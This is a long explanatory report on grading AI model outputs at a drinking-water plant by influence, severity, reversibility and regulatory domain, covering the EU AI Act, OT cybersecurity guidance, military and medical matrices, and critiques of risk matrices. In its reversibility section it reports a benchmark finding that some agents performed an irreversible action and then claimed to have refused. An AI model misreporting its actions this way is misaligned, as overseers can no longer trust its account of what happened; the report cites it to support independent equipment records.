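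These grades don't count safeguards, which the classification is supposed to ignore. Process safety time is a property of the process, according to a note in the IEC 61511 definition, and it is the same whether the plant has good alarms or none. The 45 minutes only indicate how long people would need. The grade doesn't mean that they will notice, so the organisation still has to provide an alarm and test it. The influence grade also includes a question about time, but that question concerns the minutes before someone acts on the advice, and process safety time starts afterwards.

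The condition about delaying the response gives the worst grade to the maintenance date and the draft limit, which look easiest to take back, and the best grade to the setpoint that moves the pump. This is reasonable because the date and the limit both weaken the plant's defences against a bad dose. Applied strictly, the condition also grades the shift summary (output A) as unrecoverable, since it can leave out falling chlorine. That seems too harsh while the operator looks at the live reading every fifteen minutes. The plant could reasonably treat A like C if the summary always includes the chlorine trend, copied directly from the analyser's records.

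### Attempts to compute reversibility

Computer scientists were trying to calculate reversibility long before language models existed. In classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the starting state. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces how later work in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, turned this yes-or-no property into a matter of degree. In 2017, Eysenbach and colleagues trained agents to reset their surroundings, so that the agents could avoid states from which they couldn't return. In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a model to tell which of two situations normally comes first. If one nearly always precedes the other, the step between them is probably hard to reverse.

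The best-known early measure is relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues developed to discourage agents from causing side effects. It compares the states an agent can still reach with those it could have reached by doing nothing:

penalty = average over all states of max(0, reachability after doing nothing − reachability now)

A pump that can be running or stopped, with its seal intact or burst, has four possible states. If reachability is 1 for a state the agent can reach and 0 for any other, an agent that merely stops the pump gets no penalty, because it can start the pump again. An agent that bursts the seal and can't repair it loses access to two of the four states, so its penalty is 0.5. A discounted version accounts for time by giving lower reachability to states that take longer to reach. But the method needs a list of possible states and the ways to move between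 them, and nobody has such a list for a waterworks. It also treats every lost state as equally bad unless someone adds weights.

Recent systems for language-model agents rely more on human labels. In *POLAR*, a person labels each tool by whether another tool reverses it exactly, reverses it under certain conditions or only compensates for it. An action that can be reversed exactly scores w, the labeller's confidence, which is above 0 and at most 1. One that can only be compensated for scores w × (1 − loss), and an irreversible action scores 0. For example, making a booking that can be cancelled for a fee might score 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63. The system refuses any action that scores below 0.80, so it would refuse to make that booking.

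Kang and colleagues tested this with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a 0-to-1 scale, but scores often fell for the stronger models and on the shop tasks. The scores measure completed tasks, so they are weak evidence of how much harm the refusals prevented or how often the labels were right.

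Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can call. They judged that 333 change nothing and that 115 of the other 203 (57%) make irreversible changes. Their labels disagreed with hints supplied by the tools' developers for 118 of the 481 tools that had comparable hints, about a quarter. In 33 of those cases, the hint corresponded to a less serious class than the label, so an organisation that relied on developers' hints alone would sometimes be too lenient.

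The experiments are more informative than the labels because they tested whether changes could be undone. In one, an agent edited a file, and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the two sets of changes kept the colleague's work in all four, but left the decision to a person when both edits affected the same line. The same problem could occur at the plant if someone restored last week's controller settings to remove one bad setpoint and lost a trip limit that an engineer had corrected since.

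*WebGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that rates the risk of each action of a web-browsing agent before the agent carries it out. If the rating exceeds a threshold the user chooses, the agent pauses so the user can approve, reject or revise the action. The rating covers risk in general, so a user can't tell from it whether an action is dangerous because its effects are large or because they are permanent.

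*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. It pairs tasks so that an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. In one type of failure, some agents carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. An organisation therefore can't treat an agent's statement as proof that nothing happened, and needs a record from the equipment.

None of this work replaces the tank calculation. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to physical state in their second-highest class, "hard to recover", without distinguishing a change that leaves two hours to respond from one that leaves three seconds. Their labels could still help in judging whether digital changes can be reversed, such as whether the plant can restore an overwritten controller setting. For physical changes, engineers have to work out the answer from flows, volumes and valve speeds.

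### Many small steps

Reversible steps can add up to an irreversible change. Suppose the assistant lowers the recommended dose by 0.02 milligrams per litre each time. The operator compares each figure with the last one, sees almost no change and accepts it. After 32 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, the dose has fallen from 2 to 1.36 milligrams per litre, and by the end of the next shift it is 0.72. The operator could have reversed any single step in seconds. Comparing the recommendations with an independent estimate of the dose would reveal the drift.

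Wear accumulates in a similar way. If a pump motor lasts for 20,000 starts and normally starts 4 times a day, it lasts almost 14 years. An energy tool that recommends switching the pump off whenever electricity is expensive might raise this to 40 starts a day, and the motor would then last 500 days. The operator can reverse each stop by starting the pump again, but every start permanently uses up a little of the motor's life.

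Scoring actions one at a time misses how their effects accumulate. *POLAR* gives a sequence the score of its weakest step, which works well when a single step is irreversible. But a sequence of 20 steps that each score 0.95 also scores 0.95, the same as one step. If the scores were independent probabilities of recovery, the chance of recovering from all 20 would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. They aren't probabilities, so the 36% only illustrates how small risks can add up over many steps.

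An assessor should therefore grade an output type on the longest run of outputs that could take effect before someone checks independently. If the analyser is wrong, that run for the dosing setpoint lasts until the next hand sample. At one recommendation every fifteen minutes, a week contains 672 recommendations.

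## How the domain of use sets the class

Tracing every output to its worst outcome takes engineers a good deal of time. At a waterworks, for example, they need tank volumes to calculate how long a chemical overdose would take to reach the town. A regulator can avoid most of this work by listing sectors and functions, such as safety equipment in the supply of drinking water, and treating everything on the list more strictly. The assessor then only has to find out where people will use the output and what it does there.

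Some of these lists are law, so many organisations have to use them. From here on, we assume the water plant is in the European Union, so someone has to classify its assistant under the EU's AI Act as well as the plant's own scheme.

### What the AI Act means by a safety component

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. Companies that supply them need risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, among other things. AI that affects physical equipment usually counts as high-risk because it is a "safety component" of a regulated product or of critical infrastructure.

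The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition in July 2026. A component of a product or an AI system is now a safety component if it passes either of two tests:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

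The company that develops or supplies the system (the provider) largely controls the result of the purpose test because it writes the intended purpose. It has much less control over the result of the failure test, which depends on what the equipment does when the AI is wrong.

The Omnibus also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Another new paragraph overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, such as a dosing assistant whose errors would endanger patients. The Act's list of domains therefore includes a limited test of outcomes, so assessors can't apply the list from product descriptions alone.

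The main guide to interpreting the Act is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines were still a draft when the consultation closed on 23 July, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft predates the Omnibus and quotes the old definition, but its interpretation of "safety function" is already close to the amended text.

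### AI inside regulated products

Under Article 6(1) of the Act, AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require a third-party assessment before the product goes on sale. The laws cover products including machinery, lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. Some of them let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows official standards, but the European Commission interprets the Act to mean that the AI is still high-risk when the manufacturer does so.

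The Commission uses household gas appliances to show how the failure test works. An AI system that tunes a boiler's combustion to save gas is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire, even though the system has no safety purpose. An AI system that plans the heating around a family's habits isn't a safety component, because its failure would only leave the home cold for an evening or raise the bill.

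"Failure" here includes breakdowns, false alarms, missed detections, late outputs and gradual drift. An outcome assessor would work through a similar list of wrong, missing and late outputs. The Commission adds that the danger must be more than a theoretical possibility.

Under the Omnibus, Article 6(1) still determines which AI in a machine is high-risk, but most of the AI Act's requirements no longer apply to that AI directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

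The product route probably doesn't cover the water plant's assistant, because the assistant is separate software that displays text. The product route could cover a pressure vessel the plant bought if the vessel has built-in AI that predicts dangerous pressure and triggers a shutdown.

### AI in critical infrastructure

The other route is through Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. Its critical-infrastructure entry covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's commentary on the draft guidelines, describes the entry as a narrow gateway because a system must be a safety component as well as being used in a listed sector.

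The European Commission has published examples for this entry:

| AI system | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor for monitoring water pressure | Yes | It is a safety component in the distribution of drinking water |
| Control of traffic lights according to traffic | Yes | It has a direct impact on road safety |
| Detection of heavy objects on weak bridges | Yes | It helps prevent a collapse |
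| Predictive maintenance for gas pipelines | No | It doesn't directly control safety functions, and the existing safety systems keep working independently |
| Warnings of impending power cuts, sent to grid operators | No | It is one precaution among several, and the operator decides what to do |
| Forecasts of grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | There is no direct link between the system and potential harm |

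Most of these verdicts depend on whether the AI protects people or equipment *directly*. The Commission also mentions whether the infrastructure can run without the AI, but that can't separate the two groups. A bridge works without the detector, which the Commission compares to an emergency button and counts as a safety component. The Commission says infrastructure can also run without predictive maintenance, but gives this as a reason not to count predictive maintenance as one.

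The imbalance forecasts show how far this approach can depart from outcome grading. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead grid operators and traders, lead to poor decisions about which power stations to run, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. An outcome assessor would grade the forecast by that final disruption. The Commission instead treats the number of steps between the forecast and the disruption as a reason to leave the forecast out.

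Its reasoning about the power-cut warnings is also incomplete. It correctly says that a false warning doesn't create a power cut, but it doesn't discuss the failure to warn of a real one. Operators who have come to rely on the warnings may watch the grid less closely, and could then have too little time to switch loads if no warning appears.

The classification in the pipeline example takes safeguards into account, whereas the plant's own scheme leaves them out because they can change. Including them is easier to defend in a law that determines which companies bear a heavy administrative burden.

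### Whether advice to an operator counts

Water supply is a listed sector, so the class of the dosing setpoint (output C) depends on whether advice that an operator enters by hand is a safety component.

The European Commission says that human involvement can't change the purpose for which a provider intends a system, and that a provider can't escape the high-risk class simply by requiring a human to be involved. This would count against a vendor who argued that its system isn't high-risk because a person stands between the advice and the pump. Yet the Commission's own grid examples rely partly on the AI only giving an operator more options.

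The two positions are compatible if the grid warnings add to a system that already has other protection. Output C is the number that goes into the controller, and the plant has no automatic trip for a dose that is too low, so the output isn't an addition of that kind. It arguably passes the purpose test if the vendor advertises safer disinfection. The failure test still applies if the vendor advertises lower chemical bills, because underdosed water can kill. The Commission similarly concludes that AI that targets crop spraying to save chemicals may be a safety component if it could fail to account for people nearby.

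Output C is therefore probably a safety component. A court could disagree, because the Commission's examples require a direct link and nobody has settled whether text on a screen provides one.

The advice to postpone calibrating the chlorine analyser (output B) is harder to classify. In its chapter on products, the Commission counts detecting a need for maintenance as a safety function if neglecting that maintenance could hurt someone. In its infrastructure examples, it says that predictive maintenance is not a safety component, because other safeguards remain. At this plant, the analyser is the overdose shutdown's only sensor, so postponing its calibration can disable the safeguard that this exclusion relies on. The same argument applies to the draft trip limit (output D). Both outputs could reasonably be classed as high-risk, but a vendor who followed only the predictive maintenance examples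 would exclude output B.

### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

A system on the Annex III list can still avoid the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider must show that the system is intended to do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
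- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's assessment
- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make

The exemption doesn't apply to the product route, and a system that profiles people can never use it. A provider that uses the exemption has to document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database, though the Omnibus shortened the registration form.

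The shift summary (output A) could qualify as preparatory, if it needs an exemption at all. Output C couldn't, because the dose it recommends is the substance of the decision. The draft trip limit already contains the new number, so it influences the engineer's final assessment, although a provider might call the draft preparatory because the engineer makes that assessment.

The Act classifies systems, not individual outputs. If several AI modules jointly influence a decision in a listed use, the Commission treats them as one system, even if some modules would be exempt alone. This stops a vendor from splitting a high-risk product into parts that look harmless. One high-risk output can therefore bring the whole assistant, including its shift summaries, into the high-risk class unless the vendor can genuinely separate that output from the rest. The plant would still need its own finer classes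 to decide how carefully to treat each output.

If a provider markets a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will take its intended purpose to include them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales material promotes them. If the provider has clearly excluded water treatment but a plant uses the assistant for dosing anyway, the plant changes the intended purpose and may take on a provider's legal obligations, which few waterworks are prepared to meet.

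None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant cut-off date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. The plant could therefore run the assistant for years without any high-risk duties, so the legal timetable is a poor guide to when the plant should classify the assistant.

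### Network level and language models

Cybersecurity agencies have proposed a different kind of domain, based on where AI sits in a plant's computer network. In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Partner agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom contributed.

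The guidance arranges examples of AI use by the levels of the Purdue Model, a standard way to describe industrial networks, from the equipment at the bottom to the office at the top:

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Data for training models or spotting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
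| 2 | Supervision of one process, including operators' screens | Models that spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Maintenance predictions; recommendations that support operators' decisions |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents that improve workflows; analysis of plant data together with office data |

According to the agencies, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. The table describes established and potential uses and doesn't prohibit others. Still, the water plant's assistant is unusual because it is a language model used for a job that the agencies associate with predictive models at level 3. The plant should at least ask the vendor why a language model is the right tool for choosing a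 dose.

Network level is easy to establish, because the plant already has a diagram of its network. It measures how directly software can reach equipment over the network, which matters a great deal for attacks and faulty commands. But it is a poor guide to the consequences of advice, because a person can carry advice across any network boundary. For instance, the delivery sheet that could lead to the chlorine gas release comes from the purchasing department, at level 4.

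The agencies also warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. They conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments. The AI Act contains no equivalent statement about language models.

### What counts as making a decision

The scope of this statement depends on what "make" means. On a narrow reading, a model makes a decision only if its output takes effect without a person acting on it. Output C would then be acceptable, since the operator enters the number. The rest of the guidance somewhat supports this reading, because the agencies warn against AI making critical decisions "independently", accept recommendations to operators at level 3, and hold humans responsible for functional safety.

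On a broad reading, the model makes the decision whenever its output determines what a person then does. The agencies' reason for the warning fits this reading better, because they are concerned that invented information would mislead operators, which can happen only when a person is involved.

Suppose the operator would have entered 2.0 milligrams per litre based on flow and temperature, but enters 2.6 because the assistant shows that value. The assistant has then effectively set the number. If this usually happens, having a human formally make the decision adds little protection.

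Acceptance rates alone can't settle the question, because an operator who accepts nearly every recommendation may be right to do so if nearly all of them are good. The useful measure is what people do with the bad ones. When physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one, the model had in effect made the decision. A plant should assume the broad reading until its own tests with deliberately inserted errors show otherwise.

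"Safety decision" also needs a definition. Choosing a trip limit is clearly a safety decision, and so is choosing a disinfectant dose, even though operators do it routinely. Postponing the analyser's calibration is also a safety decision, though less obviously.

The agencies' worked example shows how easily people miss this. They assess an invented project that uses AI to predict failures of an industrial generator, and the only operational risk they list is that someone might replace equipment too early. They don't list the opposite error as an operational risk, in which the AI misses a failing generator and nobody services it, though the nuclear regulators' turbine example suggests that this error is more dangerous.

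### Federal agencies and medicine factories

The US government classifies its own uses of AI by both their influence on decisions and the effects of those decisions. In memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) called AI "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety, including effects on human health and critical infrastructure. Agencies have to test such AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight.

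OMB also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, including the safety-critical functions of infrastructure such as dams and power grids. An agency can rebut the presumption by documenting that a use doesn't meet the definition. This is a sensible way to combine the two methods, because assessors can classify a use quickly from the list but must supply the analysis if they disagree with the result.

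"Principal basis" is hard to apply. If a federal agency ran the water plant, it could claim that output C is only one basis among several, since the operator also sees the flow, the temperature and the analyser reading. Someone would have to find out whether operators weigh these readings or just enter the recommended number. The FDA's test for decision-support software has the same problem.

The EU's proposed Annex 22 to its guide on good manufacturing practice for medicines restricts AI in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft, released for consultation in July 2025, permits only models that don't change during use and always give the same output for the same input in these applications. Under the draft, generative AI and large language models should not be used in them. In other applications, qualified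 staff remain responsible for checking that the output is fit for its purpose. The final wording may differ, so manufacturers should check the text in force.

At a tablet factory, this restriction would rule out a language model that decides whether a batch is pure enough to sell, but not one that drafts training slides. Test results are more useful if the model will behave the same way after testing. The restriction can't guarantee that the model is right, because even a perfectly repeatable model will keep making mistakes if its data comes from a drifting sensor.

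If the water plant adopted the same approach, it would have to stop the assistant from producing output C, however well operators checked it. The plant would lose any improvement the assistant made to dosing, but it would avoid the difficult task of proving that a tired operator can catch a plausible error at three in the morning.

### What lists gain and lose

The main advantage of a list is speed. A purchasing manager can find out in ten minutes that water supply is on the Annex III list, before signing a contract and without an engineer. Assessors are also more likely to agree about a sector than about a worst credible outcome, and a vendor can know in advance which rules apply. Regulators need this predictability because they can't trace the outcomes of every AI product in Europe.

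A list of domains saves assessors less work once it contains words such as "direct", "critical" or "principal basis". Two assessors will agree that a waterworks supplies water, but they may well disagree about whether advice to postpone a calibration affects safety directly. They then need to trace what the advice could do, which the list was meant to make unnecessary.

Lists also include harmless uses. Suppose an AI system at a quiet village crossroads can choose only how long each green light lasts, between 20 and 40 seconds. Whatever it chooses, the signal equipment can't show green to both roads at once, and pedestrians get enough time to cross. The worst credible outcome is a short queue. Yet the Commission gives adjusting traffic lights to traffic as an example of a high-risk use. The exemptions for preparatory and procedural work are hard to apply because the system acts by itself.

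The opposite error is more serious. Suppose a pesticide factory uses a language model to advise operators how fast to feed an ingredient into a reactor. Feeding it too fast can overheat the mixture and release toxic gas over neighbouring houses. Chemical manufacturing isn't in the critical-infrastructure entry of Annex III. The product route might cover AI supplied as a safety component of the reactor's pressure equipment, but probably not a separate assistant that displays advice in the control room. The AI Act could therefore leave this assistant outside the high-risk class, while outcome grading would put it at the top of the severity scale.

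The Commission must review Annex III every year and can add uses to it, but an amendment takes time and has to meet legal conditions. A factory can trace how its feed rate could lead to a gas release now, without waiting for an amendment. If a manager doesn't find the sector in Annex III, that means only that the list imposes no duty, and the manager should still ask an engineer what happens when the advice is wrong.

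## Combining the grades into one class

An output type can now have four grades: influence, severity, reversibility and domain. The plant needs to combine them into one class, because a manager who reads "strong, catastrophic, recoverable by people, listed" doesn't know how carefully to treat the output. Organisations mostly use one of three methods. In a matrix, the class is in the cell where two grades meet. In a decision tree, the assessor answers questions in order until a branch ends in a class. In a point score, the assessor adds up points for many answers, and the band that contains the total gives the class. The same output can be near the top of the scale under one method and near the bottom under another.

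### The military matrix

MIL-STD-882E combines its four severity categories with its five software control categories. Each cell contains a software criticality index, from 1 (most critical) to 5:

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
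| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the minimum work. Index 5 requires no safety-specific work. At index 4, the programme tests the software for safety. At index 3, it does this testing in depth and also analyses the requirements and the architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code.

The index determines how closely engineers examine the software before anyone judges the risk. The table resembles an ordinary risk matrix but contains no probabilities, and the Department of Defense says it "is not an assessment of risk".

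Output C, the recommended dosing setpoint, is semi-autonomous and has a catastrophic worst outcome, so it gets index 1. Output A, the shift summary, is influential and gets index 3. The plant couldn't complete the index 1 tasks as written for output C, because nobody can review a language model's weights line by line the way engineers review code. In that case, the Department requires the programme to document the software's contribution as a high risk. The programme manager must then decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk.

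This matrix is weakest in its bottom row, where an output in category 5 gets index 5 whatever its severity. A single lenient judgement about control can therefore give index 5 to an output with a catastrophic outcome. The fourth row has a milder version of this problem, since it gives the draft trip limit (output D) the same index as the shift summary.

### The medical grid

IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) contains a smaller matrix for software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. One axis describes the patient's situation:

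- **Critical:** accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration.
- **Serious:** accuracy is vital to avoid unnecessary interventions, or timely action is important to limit irreversible harm, but there is normally enough time for the user to detect a wrong recommendation.
- **Non-serious:** accuracy is important but not critical for preventing long-term harm.

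The other axis describes what the information does. It can treat or diagnose, which means that someone will act on it immediately or soon. It can drive clinical management by guiding the next test or treatment. Or it can inform clinical management without triggering any action in the near term. Category IV has the highest impact:

| Situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive | Inform |
|---|---|---|---|
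| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software that analyses brain images to choose the treatment for an acute stroke is in category IV. Software that helps plan radiation treatment for a tumour is in category III, and software that stores blood pressure readings for a doctor to review later is in category I. If a product has uses in several situations, the highest category applies.

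Suppose critical, serious and non-serious conditions score 3, 2 and 1, and so do treat, drive and inform. Adding the two scores and subtracting 2 gives the category in every cell of the grid except the one for non-serious and inform, where the result would be 0 and IMDRF uses I. A step down on one axis therefore offsets a step up on the other. For example, software that informs decisions about a critical condition gets the same category as software that treats a non-serious one.

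The choice of row can change the category, as one of IMDRF's examples shows. Software that calculates insulin doses for diabetic patients is in category II, because IMDRF considers the condition serious and not normally time-critical. But IMDRF also treats a serious situation as critical when lay people use the software without specialist support. If patients used the calculator without that support, the same code would move to category III.

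IMDRF offers the grid as a common vocabulary and says it isn't a regulatory classification. By analogy, the shift summary would be in category II and the plant's dosing setpoint would be in category IV, since the operator acts on the setpoint within minutes and people could die.

### Influence and consequence in the FDA's draft

The FDA has proposed a similar pairing for AI that produces evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. Under its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a company first defines the question the model will help answer and the model's context of use. It then assesses "model risk", which combines model influence and decision consequence. Clinical Leader (2025) describes model influence as the contribution of the model's evidence relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how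 bad the result of a wrong decision would be.

BioSpace's *FDA’s New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* recounts a hypothetical example from the FDA. A new drug has a life-threatening side effect, and a company wants to use an AI model to predict which trial participants are likely to suffer it. Those at high risk will stay in hospital for monitoring, and the rest will go home. Model influence is high because the model alone determines where a participant goes. Decision consequence is also high because a high-risk participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction without access to proper treatment.

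If doctors also weighed blood tests and medical history before sending anyone home, the model's influence would fall, but the reaction would be just as dangerous. Nundy (2025), then an adviser to the FDA, emphasised in the slide presentation *Safety and Efficacy Perspectives in Clinical AI* that assessors rate the two factors independently. This is useful for any matrix, because an assessor who already knows that the consequence is "high" may be tempted to choose a lower influence so that the project can go ahead. Having two people assign the grades separately would make this harder.

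Model risk determines how much evidence the FDA will ask for. The document has limited authority because the FDA still marked it as a draft and "not for implementation" in June 2026.

The FDA says ASME V&V 40, a mechanical engineering standard, informed the main concepts of its framework. Engineers wrote it for physics-based models of medical devices, such as a simulation of the stress on an implant. NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, also considers both the influence of a model's results and the consequence of the decision, though the FDA cites only the ASME standard in its note on the framework's origins. Both factors apply fairly well to AI because neither depends on how the model works. Judging whether an AI model is good enough is harder, because a trained model doesn't rest on known equations the way a physical simulation does.

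### One path through a decision tree

A matrix becomes awkward with more than two grades, because a third would need a separate table for each of its values. ISO 13849-1, the machinery standard, uses a decision tree that it calls a risk graph. Each of its three questions has two answers:

1. Is the possible injury slight (S1) or serious (S2)?
2. Are people exposed rarely or briefly (F1), or often or for long (F2)?
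3. Can they avoid the hazard under some conditions (P1), or hardly ever (P2)?

Suppose the water plant has a press that squeezes water out of sludge between heavy plates. Twice a shift, a worker spends a few minutes scraping the plates by hand. The press could close unexpectedly and crush the worker's hand, so the path begins with S2. Two short exposures a shift give F1. The plates move slowly enough for the worker to pull the hand away, which gives P1. The path ends at performance level c, the middle of five levels, and the control function that keeps the press open has to reach that level. If the plates closed quickly, the last answer would be P2 and the level would be d. If the worker also had to scrape them every few minutes, the level would be e, the most demanding.

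Some answers can still offset others. A slight injury also ends at c if people are often exposed to the hazard and can hardly avoid it (S1, F2, P2). But no path from S2 ends below c, however rare the exposure, whereas the military matrix has no such minimum.

The tree also makes the reasoning easy to check, because a reviewer can see which answer led to the level. The disadvantage is that each question allows only two answers, even when an injury is on the border between S1 and S2.

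### Adding up points in Canada

Canada's federal departments use a point score to assess automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asks 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Data can contribute 55 points, impact 52, the project 22, the system 17, the algorithm 15 and the decision itself 8. The total, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level:

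| Level | Impact | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

A score like this can take many small concerns into account, and anyone can repeat the calculation. But the total can hide the answers that matter most. Suppose a system gets the maximum score for both the decision (8) and its impact (52), and zero in the other four areas. Its total is 60 of 169, or 35.5%, which puts it in Level II (moderate impact) even though it could have the worst possible effects on health, rights, livelihoods and ecosystems.

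The weight of the data questions has a similar effect. They cover matters such as personal information and security classification, which barely arise when the input is a chlorine reading. A system that scored zero on these questions and the maximum on all the others would have 114 points, or 67.5%, which is too low for Level IV. This weighting may suit benefits and permits, where misuse of personal data is a central concern, but it would be a poor way to grade the dosing setpoint. The Secretariat doesn't offer the questionnaire for that purpose.

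Mitigation can also lower the level. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultation and safeguards. A department that earns at least 80% of these points may deduct 15% from its raw risk score. For example, a raw score of 90 is 53.3% of the maximum, which is Level III. The deduction reduces it to 76.5, or 45.3%, which is Level II. Because the level determines which safeguards the government's directive requires, a department's existing safeguards can reduce the number required.

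Grading before counting the controls is meant to prevent this circularity. The Secretariat partly recognises the problem, saying that carrying out the measures required for a level doesn't change that level. The deduction is also modest and can't bring a very high score down to Level I, but it can still move a project with a raw score between about 87 and 100 from Level III to Level II.

### When nobody knows the answer

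The Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. Suppose a department has 80 points and can't answer questions worth up to 20 more. It would report 47.3%, which is Level II. If it selected the highest-scoring options for those questions instead, it would report 59.2%, which is Level III.

The instruction is defensible on practical grounds. Departments first complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when they can't know everything, and assuming the worst then could burden small projects with safeguards they turn out not to need. They complete it again before the system goes into production. This should correct any error in the first assessment, but only if someone has found the missing answers by then, and a department that finds them risks a higher level.

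Safety engineers assume the worse case until evidence justifies a better one. IEC 62304 puts unclassified medical software in its most demanding class, and the Department of Defense assigns the full risk level of the index when analysis is missing. If nobody at the plant knows how well the water mixes in the storage tank, the assessor should likewise assign the worse grade until a tracer test justifies a better one.

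### What is wrong with risk matrices

Researchers have criticised matrices for years, mainly those that combine the probability of an event with its severity. In the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) noted that many organisations and national standards had adopted such matrices, although little research had tested whether they improve decisions.

One fault Cox identifies is range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. Any loss of at least $10 million is Catastrophic under MIL-STD-882E, so a $10 million fire and a $1 billion flood are in the same column. Cox estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

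Matrices can also put risks in the wrong order. For example, a simple matrix (with invented figures) might split probability at 50% a year and loss at $500,000. A hazard is rated low if it falls below both limits, high if it exceeds both, and medium otherwise.

| Hazard | Probability per year | Loss | Rating | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump seal bursts | 60% | $100,000 | Medium | $60,000 |
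| Frost cracks a water main | 40% | $400,000 | Low | $160,000 |
| Fire in the control room | 10% | $700,000 | Medium | $70,000 |

The frost hazard has the lowest rating but by far the highest expected loss. A matrix causes most trouble when, as in this table, the more damaging events are less likely. Cox shows that a random ranking can then be better than the matrix, as the project management blog Eight to Late (2009) explains. Here the matrix wrongly ranks frost below both other hazards, while a coin toss would get each comparison right half the time. This pattern is common because many organisations face frequent small losses and rare large ones.

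Other faults come from the people who fill in the matrix. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of responses on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. It also cites Budescu, Broomell and Po, who found that people understand verbal descriptions of probability very differently even when they have guidelines for what the words mean. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, describes a review of 30 papers that promoted matrices as best practice and showed one in use. It lists range compression and centring bias, the tendency to choose the middle of the scale, among the known deficiencies.

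Some critics want to abandon matrices. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) discusses 24 problems and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* also advises against qualitative ranking, which can reverse the order of risks and hide that one risk is many times larger than another.

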